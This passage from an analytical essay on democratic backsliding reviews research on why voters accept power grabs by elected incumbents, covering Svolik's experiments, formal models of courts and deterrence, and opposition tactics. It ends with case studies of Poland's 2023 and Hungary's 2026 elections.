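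The coordination account is weakest at explaining election results. Voting is secret and takes little effort, so a person who opposes the incumbent can vote that way without knowing what others will do. Opposition parties do have to agree on whom to run, but that is a different problem. Fear of standing alone may well have kept many Hungarians from protesting, but it does little to explain why Fidesz and its ally won about 54 percent of the party-list vote in April 2022.

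## The view that many voters see it and accept it

When millions of people re-elect by secret ballot a leader who has openly weakened the courts and the press, they may prefer that leader to the alternatives even with the power grab. If so, there is often no shared wish to resist, and better information or coordination would not create one.

The Yale political scientist Milan Svolik has made the fullest case that many voters see power grabs and accept them. *Polarization versus Democracy* (Svolik 2019) examines the 197 times between 1973 and 2018 that Freedom House moved a country into a less free category. Elected incumbents were responsible for 88 of these downgrades and military coups for 46. Since the 2000s, incumbents have caused about four in five democratic breakdowns.

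Ordinary people can oppose an incumbent's gradual takeover more safely than a military coup. In February 1973, 73 percent of people surveyed in Santiago opposed a military government for Chile. The military took power seven months later, and resisting it would have meant risking death, torture or prison. An incumbent who takes power step by step usually has to win several elections, and people can oppose the incumbent in those just by voting. Svolik therefore calls ordinary people "indispensable, even if reluctant, accomplices".

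Svolik thinks these voters probably did notice, because the opposition and the press had been criticising leaders like Orbán and Erdoğan for years. Voters also expressed support for democracy in polls. In the 2000s, while Chávez was taking control of the courts, 70 to 90 percent of Venezuelans agreed with pro-democracy statements, such as that it is the best system despite its problems.

### What a vote for democracy costs

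Svolik argues that people want democracy but also want other things, and an election can force them to choose. By Poland's 2019 election, Law and Justice had attacked the courts but had also presided over fast growth and generous welfare programmes. A rural, socially conservative voter who disliked the court laws could punish the party only by voting for opponents who offered much less of what that voter wanted. This helps explain why the party won again despite the protests.

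Graham and Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America?*, put the choice into a formula. With a single policy issue, a voter's satisfaction with a candidate is

−a × (x − y)² − d × M

Here x is the policy the voter wants, y is the policy the candidate offers, and a is how much the voter cares about the gap between them. M is 1 if the candidate violates democratic principles and 0 if not, and d is how much the voter minds a violation.

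Suppose the issue is taxes, on a scale from 0 to 10, and that a is 1 and d is 10 for every voter. The incumbent stands at 8 and has packed the supreme court. The challenger stands at 2 and has done nothing wrong. A voter at 7 scores the incumbent at −1 − 10 = −11 and the challenger at −25, and so votes for the incumbent. This voter dislikes the court-packing as much as everyone else does, but dislikes the challenger's taxes more. In the earlier test, removing the incumbent would save this voter 10 and lose 24, so V is −14 and resisting isn't worthwhile even if everyone else joins in.

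If the court-packing incumbent is instead at 6 and the challenger at 4, the same voter again scores the incumbent at −11 but scores the challenger at −9, and so votes the incumbent out.

In general, the incumbent loses the voters between the midpoint of the two platforms and a point d / (2a × the distance between the platforms) further towards the incumbent's side. This shift is 0.83 in the first case and 2.5 in the second. If voters are spread evenly over the scale, an incumbent who packs the court loses about 8 percent of the electorate when the candidates are far apart and 25 percent when they are close. The loss is smaller still if most voters are near the two ends. Polarisation can therefore protect a leader who attacks democracy even if voters care about democracy as much as before.

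In a March 2026 interview, Democracy Paradox's *Milan Svolik Asks*, Svolik said that voters trade off democracy against competence and honesty as well as policy, and gave Singapore as the prime example. Before Hungary's 2010 election, a leaked recording had discredited the Socialists by revealing that they had lied to voters, so Orbán could easily have looked like the more honest choice. The same reasoning suggests that an opponent with similar policies is dangerous to such a leader. Svolik pointed out that Péter Magyar, himself a conservative, differed from Orbán mainly on corruption and democracy. A Fidesz voter who wanted to punish Orbán in 2026 therefore had to give up much less than in earlier elections.

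### What American voters would give up

To measure this trade-off, Graham and Svolik asked 1,691 Americans in August and September 2018 to choose 16 times between two invented candidates for a state legislature. They assigned each candidate's age, gender, race, profession, experience, party and two policies at random. In some contests, one candidate also held an undemocratic position, such as cutting the number of polling stations in areas that supported the other party, or telling the governor to ignore rulings by judges the other party had appointed. The rival had instead done something routine, such as serving on the committee that sets the legislature's timetable.

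Candidates with an undemocratic position got 38.3 percent of the vote, compared with 50 percent for otherwise similar candidates without one. A loss of 11.7 points would defeat most politicians, but the loss shrank as Graham and Svolik removed unrealistic contests. There were many of these, including some between two Democrats and others in which the Republican was well to the left of the Democrat.

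| Contests included | Vote share lost | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 11.7 points | 10.0 to 13.5 |
| Democrat against Republican | 10.4 points | 8.1 to 12.7 |
| ...who also differ on policy | 7.3 points | 4.3 to 10.4 |
| ...with the Republican to the right on both policies | 3.5 points | −2.6 to 9.5 |

Each voter who switches sides narrows the gap between the candidates by two votes, so a loss of 3.5 points defeats only a candidate who would have won by less than about 7. Only 5 percent of US House districts were that close in 2016, and 15 percent in 2018. But the interval around 3.5 is so wide that the real penalty in such contests could be zero, or nearly as large as in the whole sample.

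The estimates for party loyalty are firmer. When a respondent's own party fielded the undemocratic candidate against the other party, support for that candidate fell from 63.1 to 54.8 percent, so about 13 percent of the candidate's supporters defected. Only self-described independents who leaned towards a party defected in large enough numbers to defeat their own side's candidate. Respondents of both parties treated violations by their own side about half as severely as those by the other.

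They also minded some violations more than others. Candidates lost 16 points for wanting to prosecute journalists and about 10 for wanting the governor to rule by executive order if the other party's legislators would not cooperate. A conviction for underpaying taxes reduced a candidate's support more than violating democratic principles generally did.

These respondents understood what they were voting for, at least in the abstract. One to three weeks earlier, Graham and Svolik had asked them to rate a list of political practices, including the ones the candidates would later support, and the vast majority rated those as undemocratic.

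### Disapproval that changes no votes

Svolik has now run experiments of this kind in about 20 countries. In the interview, he said it is very hard to find a country, or even a group within one, where people reward undemocratic behaviour. Nearly everywhere, they punish it somewhat. In Venezuela in 2016, a narrow majority preferred a right-wing candidate who would make the electoral commission independent to a left-wing one who would keep it biased. Most left-wing voters, however, stayed with the left-wing candidate. *When Polarization Trumps Civic Virtue* (Svolik 2020) found that the more strongly partisan Venezuelans were, the more willing they were to accept undemocratic behaviour from their own side.

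In seven European countries, from Sweden to Serbia, supporters of far-right parties were less willing to put democracy first than supporters of centrist and left-wing parties. Svolik and his co-authors found that far-right voters put less weight on democracy itself, whether the violation concerned elections, checks and balances or civil liberties. These voters did not feel more strongly about their policies than others did, so stronger policy views do not explain the difference.

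Fear of the other side makes people more tolerant of violations by their own. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (Topaz, 2026) describes an experiment in which respondents were more supportive of norm-eroding policies if their own party held power. The difference more than doubled when researchers first asked people to list ways the opposing party threatened them. A more recent American study also found that views on bending the rules often depend on who gains, according to *Both Democrats and Republicans justify undemocratic actions that help their party* (Petrova, 2026), an article on the news site PsyPost.

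In *Citizens as a democratic safeguard?*, Jacob measured separately whether Polish respondents disapprove of an attack on democracy and whether they then withdraw their vote. A single question about candidates would combine the two. Respondents firmly disliked attacks on core electoral institutions, even by politicians from their own party, but their disapproval did not change how they said they would vote. Jacob looked for exceptions among the politically educated, the liberal, people opposed to unchecked majority rule, and moderate partisans, and found none.

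This is more pessimistic than the American result, in which moderates did defect. It also seems to conflict with the Polish experiment described earlier, in which people strongly attached to liberal democracy rejected candidates who opposed it. The formula could reconcile them. Disapproval means only that d is above zero, and if the parties are far enough apart, even a fairly large d changes no votes. An incumbent may therefore have little reason to worry about a poll showing that most people object to a law.

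### When partisans call it democratic

In the explanations so far, voters know that something undemocratic is going on and accept it as a trade-off. Krishnarajan (2023), in *Rationalizing Democracy*, argued that most people never feel they are making a trade-off, because they persuade themselves that what their own side did was democratic.

In October and November 2020, about 3,300 Americans read short descriptions of things an unnamed senator had done or proposed. In one ordinary description, the senator hosted a dinner for a group that wanted less immigration. In the undemocratic version, the senator also promised the group a veto over all immigration laws in return for campaign donations. Another senator proposed to cut taxes and, in the undemocratic version, to ban union leaders from running for Congress for ten years. All of these had left-wing counterparts. Respondents then rated how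 the senator's behaviour affected American democracy, from 1 (much less democratic) to 5 (much more democratic).

People noticed the violations and rated them lower on average than ordinary behaviour, but their ratings also depended heavily on the senator's politics. The most left-wing and most right-wing tenths of the sample rated ordinary behaviour about one point higher when it came from their own side. When a senator did something normal for the left, 48 percent of right-wing respondents said that it made the country "much less democratic", and 46 percent of left-wing respondents said the same about the right. Some partisans rated a violation by their own side as no less democratic than ordinary politics by the other. Surveys of more than 28,000 people in 22 democracies showed the same pattern, weaker in old, well-functioning democracies and stronger in countries that had recently backslid.

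Written explanations suggested two ways the bias arises. Some respondents ignored the violation and discussed only the policy, while others took "democratic" to mean "good for the country". The bias also remained when Krishnarajan asked people to judge the behaviour by the feature of democracy they had earlier picked as most important, so differing definitions of democracy don't fully explain it.

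This blurs the line between accepting a power grab and failing to recognise it. Krishnarajan's respondents read about the violation in a single plain sentence, so they had the facts, unlike the Poles who may have missed how several court laws fitted together. But if they sincerely thought the behaviour was democratic, they did not knowingly give anything up. They underestimated V because they liked the policy, so explaining the law to them again would not raise their estimate.

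Svolik replies that such beliefs may only be excuses for a choice already made. To avoid this problem, he first asks respondents how democratic it is for a foreign prime minister to propose, for example, prosecuting a journalist. About 15 minutes later, they choose between candidates at home, one of whom proposes the same thing. Most people have a fairly good idea of what is undemocratic, and Svolik concludes that those who then vote for such a candidate are mostly knowingly trading off democracy against other things they want.

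That conclusion may be premature, since someone can condemn a prosecution abroad and sincerely believe that the journalist at home deserves it. Krishnarajan's evidence is also open to doubt, because when nearly half of one side calls an ordinary dinner or press conference a serious blow to democracy, many of them may just be saying that they dislike the senator. Krishnarajan tried to prevent this by first asking whether they approved, but it is unclear how well that worked. There are probably many voters who knowingly accept violations and many who sincerely see none, and an incumbent can count on support from both groups.

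### Two ways to lose a democracy

Svolik assumes that voters value democracy for its own sake. *Democracy and Its Vulnerabilities* (Luo and Przeworski 2019) shows that voters can knowingly give up democracy even when they care only about who will govern them best.

In their model, as Grillo and colleagues describe it, voters value democracy because it lets them replace a leader with a better one. At each election the incumbent faces a new challenger, who may be just what voters want or worse than the incumbent. The incumbent can also rig the system a little more each term, which raises the chance of staying in office after losing voters' support.

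Voters may knowingly re-elect an incumbent who is rigging the system if they expect most challengers to be worse, a route that Luo and Przeworski call "populism". Suppose that voters want a policy of 0 and that their loss is the square of a policy's distance from 0. The incumbent offers 0.3, a loss of 0.09. A good challenger offers 0, and a bad one offers −1, a loss of 1. If a good challenger runs in only one election out of ten, the freedom to replace the incumbent is worth 0.1 × 0.09, or 0.009, per election. Removing the incumbent to protect that freedom would increase voters' loss by 0.91 whenever the challenger is bad, so voters who compare the two figures will keep the incumbent.

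Now suppose that the incumbent offers 0.9 and that good challengers turn up in six elections out of ten. Freedom of choice is then worth about 0.49 per election, and accepting a bad challenger leaves voters only 0.19 worse off than keeping the incumbent. (These sums are simplified because they leave out what the challenger might do once in office.) An incumbent this unpopular can't expect to last long by honest means. Voters foresee the rigging and oppose the incumbent whoever the challenger is, which gives the incumbent even less reason to play fair. On this second route, which Luo and Przeworski call "polarization", voters don't accept the backsliding. They want the leader gone, and the leader backslides to stay in office.

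Democracy is safe from both when the rival politicians are neither very appealing nor very unappealing to voters. Even then, voters have to let a fairly appealing incumbent gain some security in office.

In Venezuela, voter acceptance seems to explain the Chávez years far better than the Maduro years. Chávez won most of his elections comfortably while he was removing checks on his power, but Maduro stayed in power after losing voters' support.

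A popular leader's party can face much the same choice as the voters. In a model by James Hollyer and colleagues, which Grillo and colleagues summarise, party members who punish a leader for manipulating elections help preserve democracy but also help the opposition win. The party loses more by punishing a more charismatic leader, so it is less likely to do so.

### Gaining support by backing down

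Leaders sometimes become more popular after attacking an institution that most people wanted them to leave alone. Grillo and Prato (2021), in *Reference Points and Democratic Backsliding*, explain this by assuming that people judge a leader partly against what they had feared the leader would do.

In the model, the leader first decides whether to challenge a democratic norm and then how far to go. Suppose a voter would rate the leader's performance at 0.2 if the leader respected the norm, −0.04 if the leader challenged it and then mostly backed down, and −0.6 if the leader went all the way. After the challenge, the voter thinks the last two outcomes are equally likely, and so expects −0.32. If the leader then backs down, the outcome is 0.28 better than expected. If relief counts for as much as the outcome itself, the voter's overall rating is −0.04 + 0.28 = 0.24. The leader is now more popular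 with this voter than if they had respected the norm, and keeps any gains they did not give up when they backed down.

The mechanism requires voters to dislike the attack, since otherwise they would feel no relief, and to be unsure how extreme the leader is. The effect of polarisation is also less simple than in Svolik's account. Strong partisans respond less to what a leader does, so a leader gains less from scaring and then reassuring them. In Grillo and Prato's model, polarisation can therefore make attacks on democracy rarer but more severe.

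Their clearest example is Boris Johnson, who in August 2019 moved to suspend the British parliament for five weeks. Polls showed 30 percent of the public supported the move and 46 percent opposed it. Johnson's net approval fell from −7 in late July to −18 in mid-September. The Supreme Court ruled the suspension unlawful on 24 September, and Johnson promised to respect the verdict. By the end of October his net approval was +2, but he had also reached a Brexit deal with the European Union that month, which could easily explain the recovery.

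The Turkish example is even weaker evidence. Turks opposed the cancellation of Istanbul's 2019 mayoral election by 36 points. Erdoğan's net approval fell from −2.2 in March to −6.6 in April, before the electoral board annulled the result in May, then rose to +1.3 in September, after he had accepted İmamoğlu's second victory. These cases show that a leader's popularity can survive an unpopular attack, but it is much less certain that relief was the reason.

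### People who mainly want the fighting to stop

Some people neither support the leader nor want a confrontation. Topaz models a population in which anyone can defend democratic institutions, disrupt them, or leave the disruptors unpunished and think less of those who confront them. People gradually switch to whichever of these strategies is working better for others.

Defenders beat disruptors when only those two groups compete. But defending institutions is tiring and unpopular, so once disruption becomes rare, people drift from defending into the third group, which doesn't punish disruptors. When few defenders remain, disruptors meet little resistance and spread again, until defenders recover and the cycle restarts. In another version, the non-punishers and the disruptors get along well enough to coexist permanently, and the defenders disappear, even though they would still beat the disruptors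 if the non-punishers were absent.

The model assumes that the people who excuse norm-breaking are largely the same people who resent confrontation, which nobody has tested directly. Topaz cites separate evidence for each tendency. Uncivil television debates lower trust in politics, and violence by American protesters in the 1960s lost their side votes, but nonviolent protest did not. The finding about nonviolent protest is a reason not to apply the model to every march or lawsuit. Still, the model describes a kind of acceptance that the candidate experiments leave out, in which people don't particularly like the leader and just want everyone to calm down.

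### How much consent the votes show

People choosing between invented candidates have nothing at stake, so real voters may behave differently. Graham and Svolik partly tested this using an election in Montana. On the eve of a special election for Congress in May 2017, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a reporter who had been asking him about health care. He still won by 6 points. More than nine in ten absentee voters had returned their ballots before the assault, while people who voted on the day had heard the news. Graham and Svolik compared how the two groups' votes had shifted since 2016 in 87 precincts, and estimated that Gianforte lost 3.6 points among election-day voters because of the assault. Their estimates imply a loss of about 8 points in an evenly divided precinct and almost none where three-quarters of voters were Republicans.

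The pattern fits the experiment, although hitting a reporter is not a power grab and many people would object to it for other reasons. The penalty could be smaller in real campaigns than in surveys, because most voters never see a violation set out in one neutral sentence next to the candidate's tax policy. It could also be larger, because the survey made people pick someone and real voters can stay home. Graham and Svolik found that respondents who preferred an undemocratic candidate were more likely to say they would abstain.

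A bigger problem is that acceptance by many voters does not amount to acceptance by the country. Law and Justice won its parliamentary majority in 2015 with less than 38 percent of the vote, and Orbán won his two-thirds majority in 2014 with less than half, so in both cases most voters had chosen someone else. Svolik replies that leaders such as Chávez, Orbán and Erdoğan typically led their main rivals by double digits, and that this seems to hold even after allowing for manipulation. That is a fair point about their popularity, but people who hear mostly the government's side have not consented in quite the same way as people who hear both. The experiments support the narrower claim that a leader needs only enough loyal voters to win under the existing rules, and that those voters will mostly stay loyal.

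Some voters who accept a power grab later regret it, as the closet-autocrat model predicts, and Grillo and colleagues cite supporting evidence from Svolik. Regret suggests that at least part of the original consent was uninformed, as it seems to have been among the Turkish liberals who voted yes in 2010. But regret alone is weak evidence, because someone can take a known risk, lose, and be sorry afterwards, and people also turn against leaders over inflation or corruption.

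Consent to a power grab is also harder to withdraw than consent to a tax rise. A Venezuelan who voted for Chávez's constitution in 1999 could reasonably have expected to vote the government out if things went badly, but by 2024 voters could no longer do so.

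## The view that opponents lack the means or use them badly

In July 2024 most Venezuelan voters voted to remove Maduro, but he stayed in power because he controlled the electoral council, the courts and the army. According to the remaining explanation for why open power grabs succeed, this case is typical. Opponents see the problem and are willing to act, but they have few means left. Some scholars put more of the blame on the opponents, who they say had some means but wasted them on coups, strikes and boycotts.

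### Who controls the legislature

Haggard and Kaufman, in *Backsliding*, studied sixteen countries where elected leaders had weakened democracy. They describe a chain of events in which polarisation first empties the political centre, then a would-be autocrat wins both the executive and the legislature, and finally the leader dismantles checks gradually, which divides and disorients opponents. They especially emphasise the legislature. A president can do a lot of damage alone, but usually needs a compliant parliament to change the laws on courts and elections.

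Kaufman (2025) reports in *Backsliding and Democratic Resilience* that the ruling party and its partners controlled the legislature in 14 of the 16 cases. The exceptions were Brazil and the United States during Trump's first term.

Some leaders got that control by bypassing the existing legislature. In Ecuador in 2007, members of Congress tried to fire four members of the electoral council for approving Correa's referendum on a constituent assembly. Correa pressed the council to remove 57 opposition legislators. The Constitutional Court ruled against the legislators' dismissal, and the remaining members of Congress voted to remove all nine of the court's judges.

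Elsewhere the electoral system turned a modest vote into a large majority. In Turkey in 2002, Erdoğan's party won 66 percent of the seats with 34 percent of the vote, because every party in the outgoing government fell below the 10 percent threshold. In Poland in 2015, the governing Civic Platform and its allies won more votes than Law and Justice (40.4 percent against 37.6), but a new liberal party had split the centre and many votes were wasted. Opponents in such countries lost the legislature partly because they did not run together.

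These sixteen cases can't show on their own that a legislative majority makes the difference, because Haggard and Kaufman chose them for having backslid. Kaufman's newer paper therefore adds 13 countries where populists with doubtful commitments to democracy governed without doing lasting damage. (The overall average for these countries is calculated here from his regional figures.)

| Outcome | Countries | Ruling party won a majority of seats | Average peak share of seats |
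|---|---|---|---|
| Backslid into autocracy | 12 | 11 | 66% |
| Backslid but stayed democratic | 10 | 9 | 57% |
| Populist leader, no backsliding | 13 | 3, one of them with exactly half | 39% |

Polarisation doesn't seem to explain this big difference, because Bulgaria, Romania, Slovenia and Slovakia were almost as polarised as Hungary and Poland.

But the table probably overstates how much the legislature matters. Kaufman uses the largest share of seats the party won at any point, and some of those majorities came after the leader had changed the rules in the party's favor. Venezuela's figure is 100 percent because the opposition boycotted the 2005 election. A leader with a large majority is also usually popular, so the figures would also fit the view that voters accepted the power grab.

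A majority's loyalty matters as well as its size. In the Dominican Republic, the ruling party held 62 percent of the seats but split over whether President Danilo Medina could run again. The constitutional court ruled against him, although V-Dem rated the country's high court at only about 1 out of 4 for independence. South Korea's court had an even lower score when it upheld President Park Geun-hye's impeachment, which opposition legislators and defectors from the ruling party had voted for. Weak courts can evidently act against a leader whose own party is divided.

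### Why an independent court gives way

A court may let a leader accumulate power even if nobody has packed or threatened it. *Executive Absolutism* (Howell, Shepsle and Wolton, 2020) models a president who keeps claiming more authority and a court that rules on each claim. If the court accepts a claim, that much authority is lawful from then on, but if it refuses, the president's authority stays at its previous level forever.

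The president always wants more authority. The court wants the president to have a level k in normal times and more in an emergency. Its loss is the square of the gap between the authority it wants the president to have and the authority the president has.

Even with such a powerful veto, the court fails to stop the president, because there is always some small claim that it prefers to accept. Suppose the president's authority is 0.5 and the court would like it to be 0.3. A rise to 0.501 harms the court very little, even if it is permanent, while refusing would hold authority at 0.5 through every future war and depression. Since the court can still refuse the next claim, it does better to accept this one. The president understands this, never asks for too much at once, and eventually gains full authority.

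The argument depends on how bad emergencies can get. The court grants full authority at once if the size of the emergency is at least

((1 + a) / 2 − k) / (1 − d)

Here a is the authority the president already has, and d is how much the court values the next period compared with this one. With a at 0.5, k at 0.3 and d at 0.9, the answer is 0.45 / 0.1, or 4.5. The court would ideally give the president 4.8 in such an emergency, but the maximum on the scale is 1.

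Howell and colleagues assume that emergencies larger than 1 / (1 − d) are possible, which here means larger than 10. Such emergencies can be extremely rare, but the court has to believe one might come. If all possible emergencies are smaller than that, the president is no longer certain to end up with all the power in the model. Many judges probably don't believe that any emergency could justify handing over unlimited power permanently, so they would have less reason to keep giving way to the president.

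In the model, if the president always claims as much as the court will allow, the court accepts smaller additions as the president's authority grows, because there is less flexibility left to protect. Earlier concessions therefore don't make the court less likely to refuse the next claim, but they do reduce what a refusal can achieve. A court that refuses when the president's authority is at 0.2 keeps it there, but if the court waits until 0.8, it can only stop that authority from rising further.

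Howell and colleagues also try a softer rule, under which a president whose claim to power is refused may come back with a smaller one. The court still accepts some claim in every situation. Elections help only if incumbents are quite likely to lose, since a president who expects to be replaced soon may not want to leave the claimed powers to a rival.

In the model, the president never makes a claim that the court will refuse, but real presidents do, as Trump did over tariffs and the National Guard. Real courts also sometimes take back powers that earlier courts allowed, which the model rules out. The model seems to explain how American presidents have gained power over many decades better than it explains Hungary, where parliament restricted the Constitutional Court's powers and added judges to it within about two years.

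### How parties deter each other

A rival party can restrain the government even if it loses every vote in parliament, as long as it is likely to return to power and retaliate. Helmke, Kroeger and Paine (2021) argue in *Democracy by Deterrence* that every constitution leaves legal room to tilt elections. In their model, parties hold back because each expects the other to retaliate. The law matters because it determines how far each party could legally tilt elections against the other.

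Suppose that whichever party is in power can redraw the districts to gain 10 seats. If the parties alternate in power, a party that does this gains 10 seats now and loses 10 later. Neither gains much over time, so both may well leave the map alone. But if one party can gain 10 seats and the other only 3, the threat of retaliation does little to deter the first party, which would still end up 7 seats ahead.

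A constitution that treats the parties alike can still produce this imbalance. American law doesn't let legislatures target voters by party, race or income. But it does allow district maps that weaken the influence of city dwellers, as well as voter identification requirements and voting bans for people with felony convictions, which disproportionately affect minority and poorer voters. Helmke and colleagues argue that as these groups moved into the Democratic Party, neutral rules came to give Republicans more room to tilt elections and less reason to fear that Democrats would do the same to them.

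In August 2025, Texas Republicans redrew the state's congressional map to gain up to five seats. California's Democrats had threatened to do the same in their state, but this did not deter Texas. The Democrats then carried out their threat, which required a referendum because California's constitution assigns redistricting to an independent commission. Voters approved the new map that November.

Deterrence also fails if the government doesn't expect to lose. In Hungary, support for the Socialists fell from 43 percent in 2006 to 19 percent in 2010, so Orbán had little reason to worry about what they would do with his new rules. No serious rival appeared until the rules were more than a decade old.

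### Whether opponents choose the wrong tactics

The political scientist Laura Gamboa compared Venezuela under Chávez with Colombia under Álvaro Uribe, a popular president who also tried to extend his power. She sorts opposition behaviour by goal and method. A moderate goal is to block the president's project, and a radical one is to end the presidency early. Institutional methods include lawsuits and elections, while extra-institutional ones include coups, violence and boycotts. In her view, neither radical goals nor extra-institutional methods do much harm alone, but combining them can help the leader.

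Venezuela's opposition tried a coup, a general strike and an election boycott, and lost important resources each time. After the coup failed in 2002, Chávez removed disloyal officers from the army. After the strike, he dismissed about 18,000 employees of the state oil company, which had been a stronghold of his opponents. The boycott in 2005 gave his side every seat in the legislature.

Colombia's opposition worked through Congress and the courts. When Uribe's allies proposed a referendum to allow him a third term, opponents delayed the bill and documented irregularities in the referendum campaign's financing. Congress passed the bill anyway, but the Constitutional Court struck it down in February 2010, and Uribe left office that August.

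Kaufman reads the Colombian case differently. Uribe's supporters never held more than about 41 percent of the seats, so his opponents could work through the legislature. They also had a court that V-Dem rated at about 3.5 out of 4 for independence, compared with 2.3 for Venezuela's before Chávez took office. Patience is a better strategy when opponents can eventually rely on an independent court.

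In *When Does Backsliding Lead to Breakdown?*, Cleary and Öztürk simplify Gamboa's scheme and apply it to five countries. They call a response moderate if it aims to stop a particular measure, and radical if it aims to remove the leader other than by an election. A lawsuit is therefore moderate if it challenges a decree but radical if it seeks to ban the ruling party.

| Country and leader | What opponents did | What followed |
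|---|---|---|
| Venezuela, Hugo Chávez | Mostly moderate until 2000, then a coup, a strike and a boycott | Chávez consolidated his power |
| Turkey, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan | Moderate until 2007, then an attempt to ban his party in 2008 and a coup attempt in 2016 | Erdoğan consolidated his power |
| Thailand, Thaksin Shinawatra | Moderate until 2005, then protests, a boycott and appeals to the king and army | Military coups in 2006 and 2014 |
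| Bolivia, Evo Morales | Mostly moderate until 2018, then mass protests over the 2019 election | Morales resigned under military pressure |
| Ecuador, Rafael Correa | Moderate throughout | Correa stood down in 2017, and his successor restored term limits |

Nearly everyone begins cautiously because opponents don't know how far the leader means to go, and the leader doesn't know what will provoke them. In December 2003 Turkey's top generals met in secret to discuss Erdoğan's government and could not agree on what to do. Less than a month later they invited him to a briefing and asked what he had meant when he once compared democracy to a streetcar that you leave when you reach your stop.

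Opponents who expect to win the next election have a good reason to wait for it. If they lose badly, and the leader has meanwhile taken over a few more institutions, waiting another four or five years looks much worse. Cleary and Öztürk therefore expect radical attempts to remove the leader soon after a lost election, especially a second one, and they find roughly this pattern in Venezuela, Turkey and Thailand.

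Their Turkish example also helps explain the 2010 referendum. In 2008 the chief prosecutor asked the Constitutional Court to ban the AKP, and the court came within one vote of doing so. When rumours of another case spread in 2010, the government proposed its changes to the judiciary. Cleary and Öztürk doubt that Erdoğan could have built such a broad coalition for these changes if the prosecutor and the judges had not seemed to overstep their authority.

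In Ecuador, opponents took care not to give Correa a similar excuse. At a large protest in 2015, some of the crowd chanted for him to go. Jaime Nebot, the right-wing mayor leading the protest, told them they would have to vote him out.

Cleary and Öztürk may have cause and effect reversed. Oppositions that are already losing may turn to coups and boycotts because they have no other options, in which case they would have lost whatever they did. Cleary and Öztürk reply that opposition parties were weak in all five countries, and that Ecuador's opposition remained moderate even as it grew stronger.

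The point about Ecuador doesn't really answer the objection. Correa's opponents won important local elections in 2014 as the economic boom was ending, so they had good reason to wait for the next vote. If desperation produces radical tactics, an opposition that is gaining ground should be moderate. Cleary and Öztürk's account of timing, in which opponents turn radical after losing elections, fits the objection just as well.

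The Turkish coup attempt poses another problem for this view. Its organisers were Erdoğan's former allies in the Gülen movement, and the opposition parties came out against it that night, so better tactics by those parties could hardly have avoided its consequences.

Bolivia also turned out better than Cleary and Öztürk feared. In 2020, they thought the country was unlikely to return to democratic institutions that year, but it held an election in October, Morales's party won, and the interim government handed over power.

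The best evidence for Gamboa's argument is the Venezuelan boycott. The opposition chose to give up every seat in 2005, when even a weak party could have kept some by taking part. But good tactics have limits, since the Venezuelan opposition won elections in 2015 and 2024 and still did not come to power. Moderation seems to work best early, while there is still something to protect.

### How Poland's government lost in 2023

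Law and Justice came first in the election of 15 October 2023, with 35.4 percent of the vote. But the three main opposition lists together won 53.7 percent of the vote and 248 of the 460 seats, and Donald Tusk became prime minister in December.

Opposition voters in Poland already outnumbered Law and Justice's in 2019, when the main centrist, left-wing and agrarian lists won 48.5 percent of the vote against the party's 43.6. Law and Justice still got a majority of seats. In 2023 its vote share was about eight points lower, and turnout rose to 74 percent, the highest since the end of communism.

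In October 2020 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal, by then full of Law and Justice appointees, banned almost all remaining legal abortions. Huge protests followed, and support for the party fell sharply in the polls. New information about the courts can't explain this reaction, because Poles had been arguing about the court laws since 2015. But the courts now affected ordinary people much more. Someone who had never cared how parliament chose judges could see what those judges might do, so the ruling raised V for many people. It was also a political mistake by the ruling party's side.

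The economy also hurt the government. Annual inflation passed 18 percent in February 2023, and much of the party's appeal had rested on rising living standards.

Opposition unity mattered less than many people had expected. The parties spent months arguing about whether to form a single list, then ran three. That may have helped, because one of them, Third Way, gave moderately conservative voters an alternative to Tusk's party, so they could vote against the government while giving up less on policy. For the Senate, where separate candidates would have split the vote, the opposition parties agreed not to compete with each other.

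Law and Justice's opponents also still had means that Orbán's opponents had lost. Kaufman notes that the party had only a simple majority in the lower house and lacked one in the Senate, so it could not rewrite the constitution as Orbán had done. The largest private television network stayed American-owned because the president, an ally of the party, vetoed a law that would have forced its sale.

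Tusk's win gave him the government, but Law and Justice appointees still sat on the Constitutional Tribunal and the council that nominates judges, and the president could veto new laws. In December 2023 the new culture minister dismissed the heads of public television and radio, then put the companies into liquidation after the president blocked their funding. Supporters saw this as the only way to end years of propaganda, but critics, including some who had opposed the previous government, doubted that it was legal. In 2025 Karol Nawrocki, whom Law and Justice backed, narrowly won the presidency, so the vetoes were likely to continue.

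### Hungary's election of April 2026

Péter Magyar's party, Tisza, defeated Fidesz on 12 April 2026 after sixteen years of Orbán's rule. Turnout was close to 80 percent, a record. Tisza won just over half of the party-list vote and more than two-thirds of the seats, much as Fidesz had in 2010. Orbán conceded that night, and Magyar became prime minister in May.

The exposure of hidden facts helped start the collapse. In February 2024 a news site revealed that President Katalin Novák had pardoned a man who had helped cover up sexual abuse at a children's home. Novák resigned, and Judit Varga, who had countersigned the pardon as justice minister, left public life. Magyar, Varga's former husband, then publicly broke with Fidesz and released a recording in which she described officials interfering with evidence in a corruption case.

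Hungarians had heard for years that the government was corrupt, but mostly from its opponents. Magyar had belonged to the governing elite, which made him more credible to Fidesz voters, as Hobolt and Osnabrügge's findings on criticism from a leader's own side would suggest. Those voters could also switch to him without giving up much on policy, as Svolik had pointed out before the election.

The economy had been poor for several years. Inflation rose above 25 percent in early 2023, the highest in the European Union, and growth was very weak afterwards. The EU was also withholding billions of euros because of concerns about corruption and the courts, so the government's treatment of institutions was visibly costing the country money.

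Unity alone is a less convincing explanation, because the opposition had already tried it. In 2022 six parties backed one candidate for prime minister and lost by about 20 points. In 2026 opponents again united behind one alternative, this time a new party without the old parties' record in government, and several smaller parties stood aside. The choice of whom to unite behind probably mattered more than unity itself.

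These changes happened at roughly the same time, so two elections can't show how much each contributed, but they do show that the advantages Orbán had built up were less secure than they looked. The friendly media, the new districts and the cut in Budapest's seats could protect a party with a modest lead, but not one that was far behind. The electoral rules favoured the largest party, which was now Tisza. Unlike Maduro, Orbán did not try to stay in power after a clear defeat, which fits Fearon's view that elections give everyone the same signal.

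Unlike Tusk, Magyar had a two-thirds majority, so his party could amend the constitution and the cardinal laws. The Venice Commission's old worry about a government with 60 percent of the seats therefore did not apply. He soon called on President Tamás Sulyok and other senior officials from the Orbán years to resign. But the same majority would let Magyar reshape the state without anyone else's consent, as Orbán had, so Hungarians had to rely largely on his restraint.

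### How long recoveries last

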